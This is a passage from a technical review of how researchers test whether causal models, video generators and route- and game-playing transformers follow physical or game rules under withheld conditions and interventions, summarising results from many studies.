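Simple physics describes many of the relationships. For example, the light that passes through two polarisers at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is roughly proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). A tester could train an image generator on angle differences from 0 to 45 degrees, over which the light falls from 100% to 50%, and withhold 60 degrees. The correct brightness at 60 degrees is about 25%, while a straight line through the two end points would give 33%.

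Gamella and colleagues also provide a causal graph of each device. They based the links on physics and on experiments designed for each effect, and confirmed them with further randomised experiments. A link from X to Y means that intervening on X changes the distribution of later measurements of Y. A missing link doesn't prove there is no effect, because the effect may have been too weak to detect. Some common causes are unmeasured, such as the air pressure outside the wind tunnel, which affects every barometer.

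*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) built a graph for the light tunnel from the published links and found it inaccurate for its task. Methods scored on recovering such a graph may therefore lose points for finding a real effect that the graph omits. Tests of a generative model's predictions avoid this problem because the tester can set the polarisers to the withheld angle and photograph the result, which gives a correct answer even if the graph is incomplete.

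In one test of unfamiliar conditions, Gamella and colleagues predicted an infrared sensor's reading in the light tunnel. A linear regression that used only the reading's direct causes, the three colour settings, had the most stable error when the researchers intervened on other parts of the device. Regressions that also used other variables, such as readings from other sensors, were more accurate under the training conditions but less accurate when an intervention affected those variables. In the wind tunnel, a neural network had to infer the hatch position from a pressure curve, and changing only a precision setting on the barometer could make it fail.

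The light-sensor result suggests relying on direct causes, but this can sacrifice a lot of accuracy if the other variables turn out not to change. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out when a few measurements from the new environment are enough to choose. Suppose causal knowledge narrows the options to a short list of linear models, each using a different set of variables. The margin is the difference in expected squared error between the best model and a competitor in the new environment. They prove that the number of measurements needed is roughly proportional to

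log(number of models) / margin

If the margin is half as large, the tester needs about twice as many measurements, and no algorithm can reliably match the better model with fewer. Ordinary cross-validation may need four times as many. The positive result also requires plenty of training data and limits on how much the inputs shift. Larger changes to the system's mechanisms tend to widen the margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the new environment is very different.

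### Recovering the controls from images

Causal representation learning tries to find latent variables that correspond to a system's real causes, using raw data such as images. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on the light tunnel, where the causes are the three colour settings and the two polariser angles. They chose the settings to match each method's assumptions about the causes, so the main thing they did not control was how the device turned settings into images and sensor readings. For comparison, they replaced the device with a noise-free simulator given the same settings.

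All three methods failed on the real data, but not for the same reason:

- Contrastive learning, which compares data from different interventions, scored 0.89 out of 1 for recovering the causes from simulated images but only 0.29 from real ones. The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the real images, since the method assumes there is none.
- CITRIS, which uses sequences with known interventions, failed on both. The latent variables it assigned to each cause explained only 12% of the variation in the simulated data and 9% in the real data.
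- A method that compares several kinds of measurement recovered the colours but not the polariser angles, with similar results on real and simulated data. The angles were not missing from the images, because a network trained with the correct answers could read them.

Only the first result clearly shows that a method depends on an unrealistic assumption. The other two methods may have failed because of their network architectures, training procedures or limited data. The researchers tried many training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule this out.

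### Do simulators favour methods that share their assumptions?

Researchers often test a new method on simulated data they generated themselves to fit its assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge call this an inherent conflict of interest. The contrastive method is one example of how misleading such a test can be, and *The Causal Chambers* contains another. A program that searches for equations recovered the polariser law in every run on simulated data with Gaussian noise. On measurements from the real light tunnel, the equation it returned depended on its random starting point, although all the equations fitted about equally well.

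A method's advantage can also disappear as the data become less like the simulator. CIDER-FM is a network trained on simulated causal systems to predict the distribution of an outcome under an intervention. Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026, *CIDER-FM*) gave it a mixture of observational data and data from experiments on other variables, and compared it with linear regression and with a version that received the same amount of purely observational data. The table gives the mean squared error, which is comparable only within a column.

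| Method | Linear simulations | Nonlinear simulations | Light tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER-FM with experiments | 139 | 289 | 6,810 |
| CIDER-FM without experiments | 511 | 299 | 6,861 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 836 | 2,588 | 7,099 |

In the linear simulations, the experiments reduced the error by almost three quarters. On the light tunnel they made almost no difference, and even linear regression was only 4% worse than the full model. The standard errors there are 340 to 400, larger than any of the differences in error. The results from the nonlinear simulations had already given some indication that the improvement might not carry over, which is a reason to test on several kinds of simulated system.

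Models trained on simulations can work on real data. *CDFM* (2026) describes a network that learned to infer causal graphs entirely from simulated systems and then performed strongly on two light-tunnel tasks. Simulators are the only practical way to obtain thousands of different causal systems. The objection to relying on them is strongest when one group designs both the method and its only simulator.

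Tests on a laboratory device can't show whether a method will work on cells or the climate, because the device is much simpler and its designers chose it for being well understood. Gamella, Bing and Runge accept this and argue that only failure is really informative, because a method that can't handle a few lamps and polarisers will probably struggle with more complicated systems. This argument is convincing for methods meant to work in general, but weaker for a method designed for a different kind of data. The failure also has to come from the method and not from a faulty implementation. Running the same code on a simulated copy of the device, as they did, helps rule out a faulty implementation.

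Devices can also reveal errors that a simulation doesn't produce. After his simulations, Bai tested the time-series models on both tunnels, where randomised settings had established the true effects. In the simulations, the models had overestimated the effect of X when there was a common cause. On the wind tunnel, they predicted 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect of changing the intake fan's power, and on the light tunnel 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect of changing the red light. Bai then retrained Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series in which X varied independently of Z. In the simulations, this removed about 80% of the error due to the common cause. The predicted effect rose to about 0.7 times the true one on the wind tunnel, but to between 1.6 and 2.1 times on the light tunnel.

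## Measuring which physics a generated video obeys

A tester can compare a light sensor's reading directly with a prediction. This is harder with a generated video, which contains only pixels, and their motion can look natural while following the wrong law. For example, a ball dropped from 1.25 metres lands after 0.50 seconds on Earth and 1.24 seconds on the Moon. The ball speeds up smoothly in both cases, so a viewer may well mistake the slower fall for slow-motion footage.

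Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six generators the first frame of a ball about to fall from a known height h, then timed the fall t in the generated video. The implied gravitational acceleration is 2h/t². Each model's average was between 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second squared (m/s²), compared with 9.81 on Earth.

A generated video has no fixed scale or clock, so these low values might only mean that the models produce slow motion. The researchers therefore sped up all of a model's videos by a single factor. This brought most of the averages close to Earth's value, but individual falls still varied enormously, from 1.3 to 29 m/s² for Google's Veo 3. They also ran a test that doesn't depend on scale or clock, in which two balls drop at the same moment from different heights:

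t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

A ball that starts four times as high should take twice as long to land, whatever the strength of gravity or the playback speed. The generated videos broke this rule too. In Veo 3's videos, the higher ball took on average almost seven frames longer than the lower one to fall the same distance.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the idea to eight phenomena and newer models. In one scene, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps and should arrive together. For most phenomena, the score is

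1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, here the arrival times. Arrivals after 1 and 3 seconds would score 0.5. No generator averaged more than 0.42, although all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. The averages may mix wrong physics with unusable videos. On collisions, for example, the test only asks which of two blocks slides further. Guessing would be right half the time, yet every model scored below 8%, so many of the videos probably showed no usable outcome.

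### Plausibility ratings

Many benchmarks rely on people or AI models to judge whether a video looks physically plausible. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, on videos that either obeyed or broke the rules above. The best model was right 66% of the time and the other three between 50% and 55%, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

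*PhysWeep* had a small vision-language model rate 630 generated clips from 1 to 5. The ratings were practically uncorrelated with how well the motion fitted a physical law (correlations of −0.16 to 0.08, depending on the generator). The model gave a 5 to a clip in which the object's path dissolved into noise and a 1 to a clean fall. *PhysWeep* tested only this one small model with one prompt, so a stronger judge might do better.

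Comparing a generated video with a correct one pixel by pixel can be just as misleading. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of ten generators with simulated videos of the same scenes. A video that only repeated the first frame beat all ten on three standard measures of similarity. Most of the picture is background, so a video in which nothing moves gets most of the pixels right.

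### Recovering a parameter from pixels

In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban measured whether generators deliver the physics that a user requests. For each clip, they:

1. chose a value for one physical parameter and drew a simple scene, such as a dark disk about to fall;
2. gave the generator the first frame and a text describing the value, for example as gravity on the Moon or on Jupiter;
3. located the disk in every generated frame;
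4. fitted the law of motion to these positions and read off the parameter.

For a falling ball, the height is y = y₀ + v₀t − ½gt², so the curvature of height plotted against time gives g. Suppose the ball is at heights of 2.00, 1.95 and 1.80 metres in three frames 0.1 seconds apart. It falls 0.05 metres and then 0.15 metres, a difference of 0.10 metres, so g = 0.10/0.1² = 10 m/s². More frames reduce the effect of tracking errors and show whether the equation fits at all.

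The researchers used five scenes and six parameters. In the table, "common" and "rare" refer to natural video.

| Scene | Parameter | Read from | Common values | Rare values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ball | Gravity (m/s²) | Curvature of the path | 5 to 15 | 1.6, 3, 20, 25 |
| Bouncing ball | Restitution (rebound speed / impact speed) | Ratio of bounce heights | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2, 0.35, 0.97 |
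| Sliding object | Friction coefficient | Acceleration along the slope | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.01, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Pendulum | Frequency (radians per second) | Time per swing | 2 to 5 | 0.5, 1, 8, 12 |
| Pendulum | Damping ratio | How fast the swing shrinks | 0.02 to 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Mass on a spring | Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Time per oscillation | 20 to 80 | 5, 10, 200, 400 |

A generated object may also jump, melt or stay put, and then a fitted parameter is meaningless. The fit gate therefore excludes any clip in which the fitted law explains less than 80% of the variation in the tracked positions. As a check, the researchers applied the same procedure to correct simulator videos and found an average error of 0.3%.

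### Requested and measured values

Two numbers summarise how well a generator follows the requests:

recovery error = average of |measured − requested| / |requested|

extrapolation gap = recovery error at rare values − recovery error at common values

The paper adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A gap of zero is good only if the recovery error is small, because a model that is equally wrong everywhere also has no gap.

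Earlier work suggested two ways in which a generator might fail at rare values. It might return to a default, such as Earth's gravity, or it might stick at the nearest familiar value, as in the case-based generalisation that Kang and colleagues reported. As formulas:

return to a default: measured = α · requested + (1 − α) · default

sticking at the edge: measured = min(requested, edge)

With α = 1 the model follows the request, and with α = 0 it always produces the default. For example, if the default is 9.8, the familiar range ends at 15, the request is 25 and α is 0.2, the first formula predicts 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 9.8 = 12.8, while the second predicts 15. The second formula covers requests above the familiar range; for requests below it, sticking would mean taking the larger of the two values. The paper's prior-reversion index is 1 − α. Its case-based index is 1 minus the ratio of the second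 formula's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three open generators as published, without further training. The table shows the results for a falling ball at common values. The slope is the change in measured gravity per unit change in requested gravity, so it should be 1.

| Generator | Clips that passed the fit gate | Slope | Recovery error |
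|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 20% | −0.015 | 0.85 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 80% | 0.070 | 2.02 |
| DynamiCrafter | 64% | −0.025 | 0.78 |

None of the three models measurably responded to the request. LTX-Video mostly left the ball near its starting position, even when the prompt described extreme gravity and violent acceleration. The other two produced clean falls, but at the wrong rate.

### The effect of the sampling seed

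The sampling seed determines the noise from which a diffusion model starts. With one seed, CogVideoX's ball accelerated at 11.4 ± 0.03 m/s² for every requested value from 5 to 15 m/s². With another seed, it accelerated at about 7.1 m/s². Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the seed, rather than the request, determines the physics in CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter.

Averaging over seeds would hide this. The mean of 11.4 and 7.1 is 9.25, close enough to Earth's gravity that a tester might conclude the model had learned it with slight noise, even though neither seed produces a ball that accelerates at 9.25. The test also has to combine every requested value with every seed. In a simulation where the seeds happened to correlate with the requested values, a generator whose output did not depend on those values had a slope of 1.006, almost the same as the slope of 1 expected from a generator that matched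 them exactly.

The reported size of CogVideoX's error, 2.02, is doubtful. The paper gives both accelerations as negative, which it says means downward. But downward accelerations of 11.4 and 7.1 would give an average recovery error of about 0.4 over the five common requests. Upward accelerations of the same size would give about 2.1, close to the reported value. Unless other seeds behaved very differently, either the ball accelerated upwards or the calculation mixed two sign conventions. The slope would be near zero in either case.

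Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether either failure formula could predict withheld measurements, and neither could in any of the eight cases with enough data. This is weaker evidence against a single default than it seems, because a model that always returns to the same default produces the same value for every request, and a constant prediction cannot explain any of the variation. The test would therefore have rejected both formulas even for such a model.

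A seed determination index separates the possibilities better. It estimates the share of the variation that comes from the seed:

index = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)·W)

B is the variation between seeds, W is the variation within a seed (both as mean squares), and n is the number of clips per seed. With five clips from each of the two seeds above, B is about 46 and W about 0.02, so the index is 0.998. The index would be near zero if B and W were about equal.

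The index exceeded 0.9 in five of the eight cases, including CogVideoX's falling ball (0.92). For DynamiCrafter it was only 0.34 for the falling ball and 0.18 for the sliding object. Both models had an index of 0.997 for the bouncing ball, but CogVideoX's restitution was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every seed, so the differences between seeds are too small to matter. CogVideoX seems instead to have a single default, in which the ball loses almost no energy. The evidence that the seed determines the physics is therefore strong for CogVideoX's falling ball and much weaker in the other cases.

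The test also covers few cases. Only 152 of 1,070 clips passed the fit gate, and ten of the 18 combinations of model and parameter produced no usable clip at common values, partly because some clips were too short to show a full oscillation. The scenes were plain disks on empty backgrounds, unlike most training videos. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a model unable to draw such scenes would produce scattered values, not tight clusters. This argument is good for the clips that passed, but nobody knows what the models would do in the other cases if they could draw them. A statistical test could rule out a response as weak as a slope of 0.2 only for LTX-Video's falling ball.

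Other work makes it plausible that the seed influences motion. *Search2Motion* (2026) notes that video diffusion models determine the coarse motion early in denoising, when the sample is still close to the starting noise. *Retrieving and Refining Winning Noise Tickets for Diffusion-Based Motion Generation* (2026) found that in a model of human movement, particular seeds tend to produce movement in particular directions and of particular body parts.

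### Newer generators and more realistic scenes

*PhysResponse* tested newer models on everyday scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, with prompts that state gravity, friction and speed as numbers. Because objects collide in these scenes, no simple curve fits their paths. To estimate a parameter, *PhysResponse* reran each scene in a physics simulator with many candidate values and chose the one whose simulated motion best matched the tracked objects. It had to hold the other parameters fixed because some combinations produce the same motion. For example, a sliding book slows down at a rate equal to the friction coefficient times gravity, so a coefficient of 0.2 under 10 m/s² gives the same motion as 0.4 under 5 m/s².

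On correct simulated videos, this method's gravity measurements were off by 3.6%. On the generated videos, the gravity error ranged from 74% to 140%, even though the researchers kept only the best-measured tenth of the results in each scene. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, but in one scene that called for the Moon's gravity, its objects accelerated downward at 11.8 m/s². The failure to follow the requested gravity is therefore not limited to older models or plain disks. The researchers used only one seed, so they could not check whether these models also have seed-specific defaults.

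They also tested 51 pairs of videos in which a change should reverse the outcome, such as whether the book tips the can onto a shelf. The best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged when the prompts described what should happen, but no model exceeded 12% when the prompts left that out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in general terms in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*. When a generated apple falls, the model may have learned the dynamics or may just be following the text. A video can also show the right outcome with incorrect physics. Of 2,385 gravity measurements, 929 had a large error even though the outcome was right.

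### Pairs of videos that should differ

Comparing two videos can reveal whether a model responds to a change even when nobody can recover a parameter. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 319 pairs of prompts for real pictures from driving and robot-arm recordings. Both prompts in a pair start from the same picture and differ in one physical respect. For example, a car crawls forward in one prompt and launches at full power in the other. The prompts don't mention the outcome, such as how far the car gets.

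Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, answered yes-or-no questions about whether the videos show the requested actions, whether the motion obeys physics, whether the surroundings stay the same, and whether the outcomes differ in the right direction. It answered the first three for single videos as well as pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Physics, single videos | Physics, pairs | Right difference in outcome | Average of the four paired scores |
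|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 27.0% |

The outcome column is more informative than the average, because a generator that returned the same video for both prompts would presumably still average 25% by passing the check on surroundings every time and failing the other three. HunyuanVideo averages 27%, which is barely better.

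Cai and colleagues emphasise that two videos can each look convincing yet fail to differ as they should. Such pairs are fairly rare, although the gap between single and paired scores is large. In 314 pairs, both videos passed every single-video check, and 91.7% of these pairs also had the right difference in outcome. Most paired failures therefore involve at least one video that is visibly faulty on its own.

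The models did best when the change was easy to see. The outcome was right in 40% of pairs that varied the strength of an action, but only 14% of those that varied surface friction and 7% of those that varied an object's mass. A heavy box and a light one may look identical in the first frame, so the model has to use the text. Each prompt had only one video, so some pairs may have differed in the right direction because of the starting noise.

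The judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (84%). AI judges performed poorly in *Principia*, but they had to check a precise ratio of fall times, which is harder than seeing that one car stops sooner than another.

A simulator can provide the correct version of both videos. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates chain reactions, then removes, moves or resizes one object or changes its mass. Nine models rarely produced the right changes in motion and often altered motion that should have stayed the same. *CRONOS* (2026) tests for this second error separately by changing things that should not affect the motion, such as the camera angle. The task is still hard when a model starts from a complete video. In *PhyCoVE* (2026), the best of seven video-editing models reproduced only about a seventh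 of the physical change that an edit should cause.

### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results after training existing generators for one task. An earthquake shakes a ceiling with a lamp hanging from it, and the model has to generate 12 seconds of the lamp's motion. It receives the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's displacement as numbers, and two numbers describing the lamp's length. It generates two seconds at a time, continuing from the last two seconds of its own output.

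The researchers adapted six generators by training small added modules on 5,206 simulated videos. They used the usual training objective for video generation, with no term for correct physics. They then tested the models on 400 unseen cases with new earthquakes, buildings, lamp lengths or hanging objects. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing. Afterwards, their average errors ranged from 18.7 millimetres for Wan, which is less than one pixel, to 62 millimetres for SANA.

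To check that the motion depended on the shaking, the researchers halved, switched or stopped it after six seconds. The original and edited versions share their first half, so the model should change only the second half. The score compares the generated change with the true one:

error = size of (generated change − true change) / size of the true change

Li and colleagues counted a case as passed if the model scored below 0.5 and had a positive correlation with the true change. A model that ignored the edit would score above 0.74 in every case. Wan passed 60 of the 63 cases, SANA passed 27, and the other four models each passed between 53 and 63.

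A small average error could still hide a violated law, because most of the swings in an earthquake are small and simple. The researchers therefore tested three effects, each of which contributes less to the motion than the one before:

- Resonance. Slow shaking carries the lamp along with the ceiling, shaking near the lamp's natural frequency builds up a large swing, and fast shaking hardly moves it. All six models reproduced this pattern, with errors of at most 6% at resonance.
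- The arc. The rod is rigid, so a lamp at distance D from the pivot that has swung sideways by x must rise by D − √(D² − x²). With D = 1 metre and x = 0.5, that is 13 centimetres. Five models kept the lamp close to its arc, but SANA did not at larger angles.
- The lengthening period. A pendulum takes slightly longer per swing when it swings further:

T(θ₀) = Tₙ · (2/π) · K(sin(θ₀/2)) ≈ Tₙ · (1 + θ₀²/16)

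Here θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing in radians, Tₙ is the period of very small swings, and K is a standard function called the complete elliptic integral. A one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds per swing at 10 degrees and 2.15 seconds at 60 degrees. The training videos contain little evidence of this difference, because the terms that produce it make up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and only 1% of the two-second training windows include swings beyond 45 degrees.

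To test the third effect, Li and colleagues released the lamp from different angles with no earthquake. Given two seconds of a correct swing, five of the six models lengthened the period roughly as they should. The models might have copied the period from those two seconds, so the researchers replaced them with an artificial swing whose period doesn't depend on its size. The models still lengthened the period almost as much.

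### The law and the starting state

When the models received only one frame of a lamp held at 45 or 60 degrees, only Wan lengthened the period correctly, and it did so with just three of four seeds. HunyuanVideo and Helios left the lamp hanging motionless in all 40 releases from 60 degrees.

Predicting a pendulum's motion requires its angle, its speed and the law of its motion. Two seconds of video show the angle and speed, but a single frame shows only the angle. In training, every 12-second video started with the lamp at rest, hanging down. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the law but could not infer the starting state from an unfamiliar pose. The evidence supports this, because the same model that froze the lamp at 60 degrees could continue the swing when given video that ended in that pose. All six models also nearly always set the lamp swinging from 10 or 20 degrees,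 which are close to the poses in training. A tester who tried only single frames would have wrongly concluded that HunyuanVideo had not learned how a pendulum swings.

The models also handled lengths outside the training range. Training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the tests included 0.70 and 1.76. The researchers calculated the length that best fit each generated swing. For Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios, this length was always outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, whereas using the nearest training length would have given an error of 14–17%. These results are good evidence that the models don't just default to the nearest training length, at least this close to the training range.

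Wan reproduced brief events less accurately. In a related experiment, it learned to generate a block rocking on a shaking floor. A real block loses speed whenever it strikes the floor, but the generated block lost only 31% as much. Small errors also accumulate, because each two-second piece starts from the previous one. Supplying the true preceding frames removed 61–76% of the sideways error over the following two seconds.

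### Why the results differ

| Study | Training for the task | How the model learns the condition | Does the motion follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysWeep* | None | Text | No measurable response |
| *PhysResponse* | None | Text with numbers | Hardly |
| *PhysResponse*, after training | 16 types of interaction | Text with numbers, plus a number encoder | Partly |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 5,206 videos of hanging lamps | Video and numbers for the shaking, the picture for the length | Mostly |

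Training for the task can make a model's physics more accurate. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small added module on just 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised one model's average gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², still only about two thirds of Earth's. It also improved the timing of two balls falling together, which the clips never showed, so the model may already have contained much of what it needed. In *PhysResponse*, training reduced the gravity error on four unseen types of interaction from 140% to between 40% and 69%. These interactions involved no new objects or parameter ranges, so the result is evidence only of transfer to new types of interaction.

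How the condition is given to the model probably matters too. A still picture doesn't show how strong gravity is, so a model has to connect a word or number with a rate of falling. A lamp's length is visible, but Li, Wang and colleagues also gave their models a number for it, then made the number disagree with the picture. The change in the number should have altered the period by 17%, but the period in Wan's videos changed by only 0.31%. The number and the picture always agreed in the training videos, so the data didn't determine which one the models should use. Training data meant to teach a model to obey a number should include videos in which only the number reveals the answer.

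Showing a model the requested gravity in a picture doesn't always help. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban also gave DynamiCrafter a second frame, from the middle of the fall, in which the object's height depended on the requested gravity. The model then generated almost no fall, whatever gravity was requested.

The studies also differ in how far they test beyond the training range. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the longest test lamp swings only about 8% more slowly than the longest training lamp. Kang and colleagues tested balls up to 50% faster than any in training. But in *PhysWeep* the generators failed to respond even to common values, so distance from the training range can't explain its results.

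Pretraining on ordinary video seems to help with unfamiliar conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos. Their errors on validation cases were only about half of Wan's, and after two seconds of a correct swing they also lengthened the period. But they extrapolated worse. For lamps outside the training range, they produced a length beyond that range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three objects, both models merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp was in every training video.

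Pretraining alone isn't sufficient, since the pretrained generator that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on moving balls still failed at unfamiliar speeds. Their models and the lamp models differ in too many ways to identify what caused the different results. The lamp models were given a continuous record of the shaking, had less far to extrapolate, and started from newer generators.

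## Changing the rules for models of routes, games and orbits

Models of routes and board games are easier to check than video models, because every output is a symbol, such as "north" or "column 3", that is either legal or illegal. With a generated video, the tester has to measure the motion before comparing it with a physical law. The route and game models are autoregressive transformers, the type of network behind language models, and each symbol is one token. It is harder to find out whether a model that makes legal moves has learned the rules.

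### Why legal moves are weak evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds that can be described by a finite automaton, which is a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each legal token. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection and destination, and the tokens are compass directions.

The usual test checks whether the model's most probable next token is legal. A model can do well on this test without tracking the state of the game. In a simplified Connect Four, for example, players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is illegal only when its column is full. A model that picks columns at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

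Longer continuations are more informative. Suppose column 1 has room for three more disks on one board and two on another. Both boards allow "1" and "1, 1", but only the first allows "1, 1, 1", so that is the shortest continuation that distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea, counting a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

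- Compression uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The pair scores 1 if every continuation that the model accepts after the first is also accepted after the second, and 0 otherwise.
- Distinction uses two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the states.

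### Taxi routes with forced detours

The researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. One training set contained shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points. Another contained shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. Each model received an origin and a destination and had to generate the turns between them.

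In the detour test, each turn the model chose had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal turn. This intervenes on the turn and leaves the street map unchanged. The last four columns give the share of valid routes at each detour probability.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
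| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of routes of that length. Nearly a third of the routes failed at that rate, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to cause a failure.

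However, a taxi that follows shortest paths never leaves its route, so the first training set contains no examples of recovery. The data determine the correct turn after a detour only if we assume that the next turn depends on the current intersection and destination, and not on how the taxi got there. Distinction recall is also low partly because of the training data, since a model that had learned the shortest paths perfectly would still reject legal turns that lead away from the destination. The random-walk model was trained on far more varied routes, and on many more of them, 91 million compared with 2.9 million.

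Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly.

They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and many crossings that would require flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much more accurate, so they concluded that the model had not just made occasional errors while using a correct map.

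### Looking for a map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by examining the random-walk model's internal activity. They averaged this activity over many visits to each intersection to get one vector per intersection. They could then identify the taxi's position by matching the model's activity to the nearest vector, which worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

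The model also uses these vectors. When the researchers replaced the vector for the current intersection with the vector for another one, the model's next move was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. When they substituted the vectors of random intersections, this happened in only 8%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the model tracks its position. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network's internal space. Late in a ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection rather than at the true one. Only 0.1% of training states were at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map.

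Their results also cast doubt on the compression measure. They examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and could read the correct position from the model after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Moving the destination further away reduced compression from 0.983 to 0.167, but the position remained readable in 99.8% of cases. A low score can therefore result from a difficult continuation even when the model represents its location correctly.

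They also strengthened the correct position signal after every move. In a harsher test that forced the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, this raised success under detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. The result supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed even when the tester supplied the position. The same readout worked for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one, so the diagnosis of a poor map seems right for those two models but wrong for the random-walk model.

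Better training also reduces the errors. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random-walk data six times instead of once. An ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time with random detours at 75% of turns, and its compression was 0.65. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, these figures rose to 95% and 0.71. Training it to predict eight tokens ahead gave 95% and 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens also helped on the shortest-path data, with detours at 1% of turns.

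Random detours estimate how often a model fails, but they may miss rare failures that an adversary could find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for legal sequences of chess moves after which a model makes an illegal move. It found that models trained on various datasets and with several methods were easy to break this way.

### Fine-tuning on small new tasks

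Forced detours test a model on its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained model brings to a new task. Many functions fit a handful of examples, so the function that the model settles on reveals its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others. Their inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Create a small dataset whose labels depend only on the true state.
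2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on it, which means continuing to train the model on the new task.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with many different labellings and compare the predictions with those that the true state would favour.

Their simplest example is an agent that moves along a line of five positions. Each dataset assigns every position a 0 or a 1 at random. Two measures summarise the results:

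R = probability that predictions agree for two sequences with the same state

D = 1 − probability that predictions agree for two sequences with different states

The researchers rescale R and D so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always predicts 0 would have a perfect R but a D of 0. On the line, a transformer scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both models always made legal moves.

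In Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game apparently made the network more likely to treat different boards alike, especially boards with the same legal moves. D was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves.

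This grouping doesn't prove that the model lacks a detailed representation of the board. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar vectors but remained distinguishable. Training on Othello also helped the transformer answer other questions about the board. For example, it judged whether black or white had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without that training.

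### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

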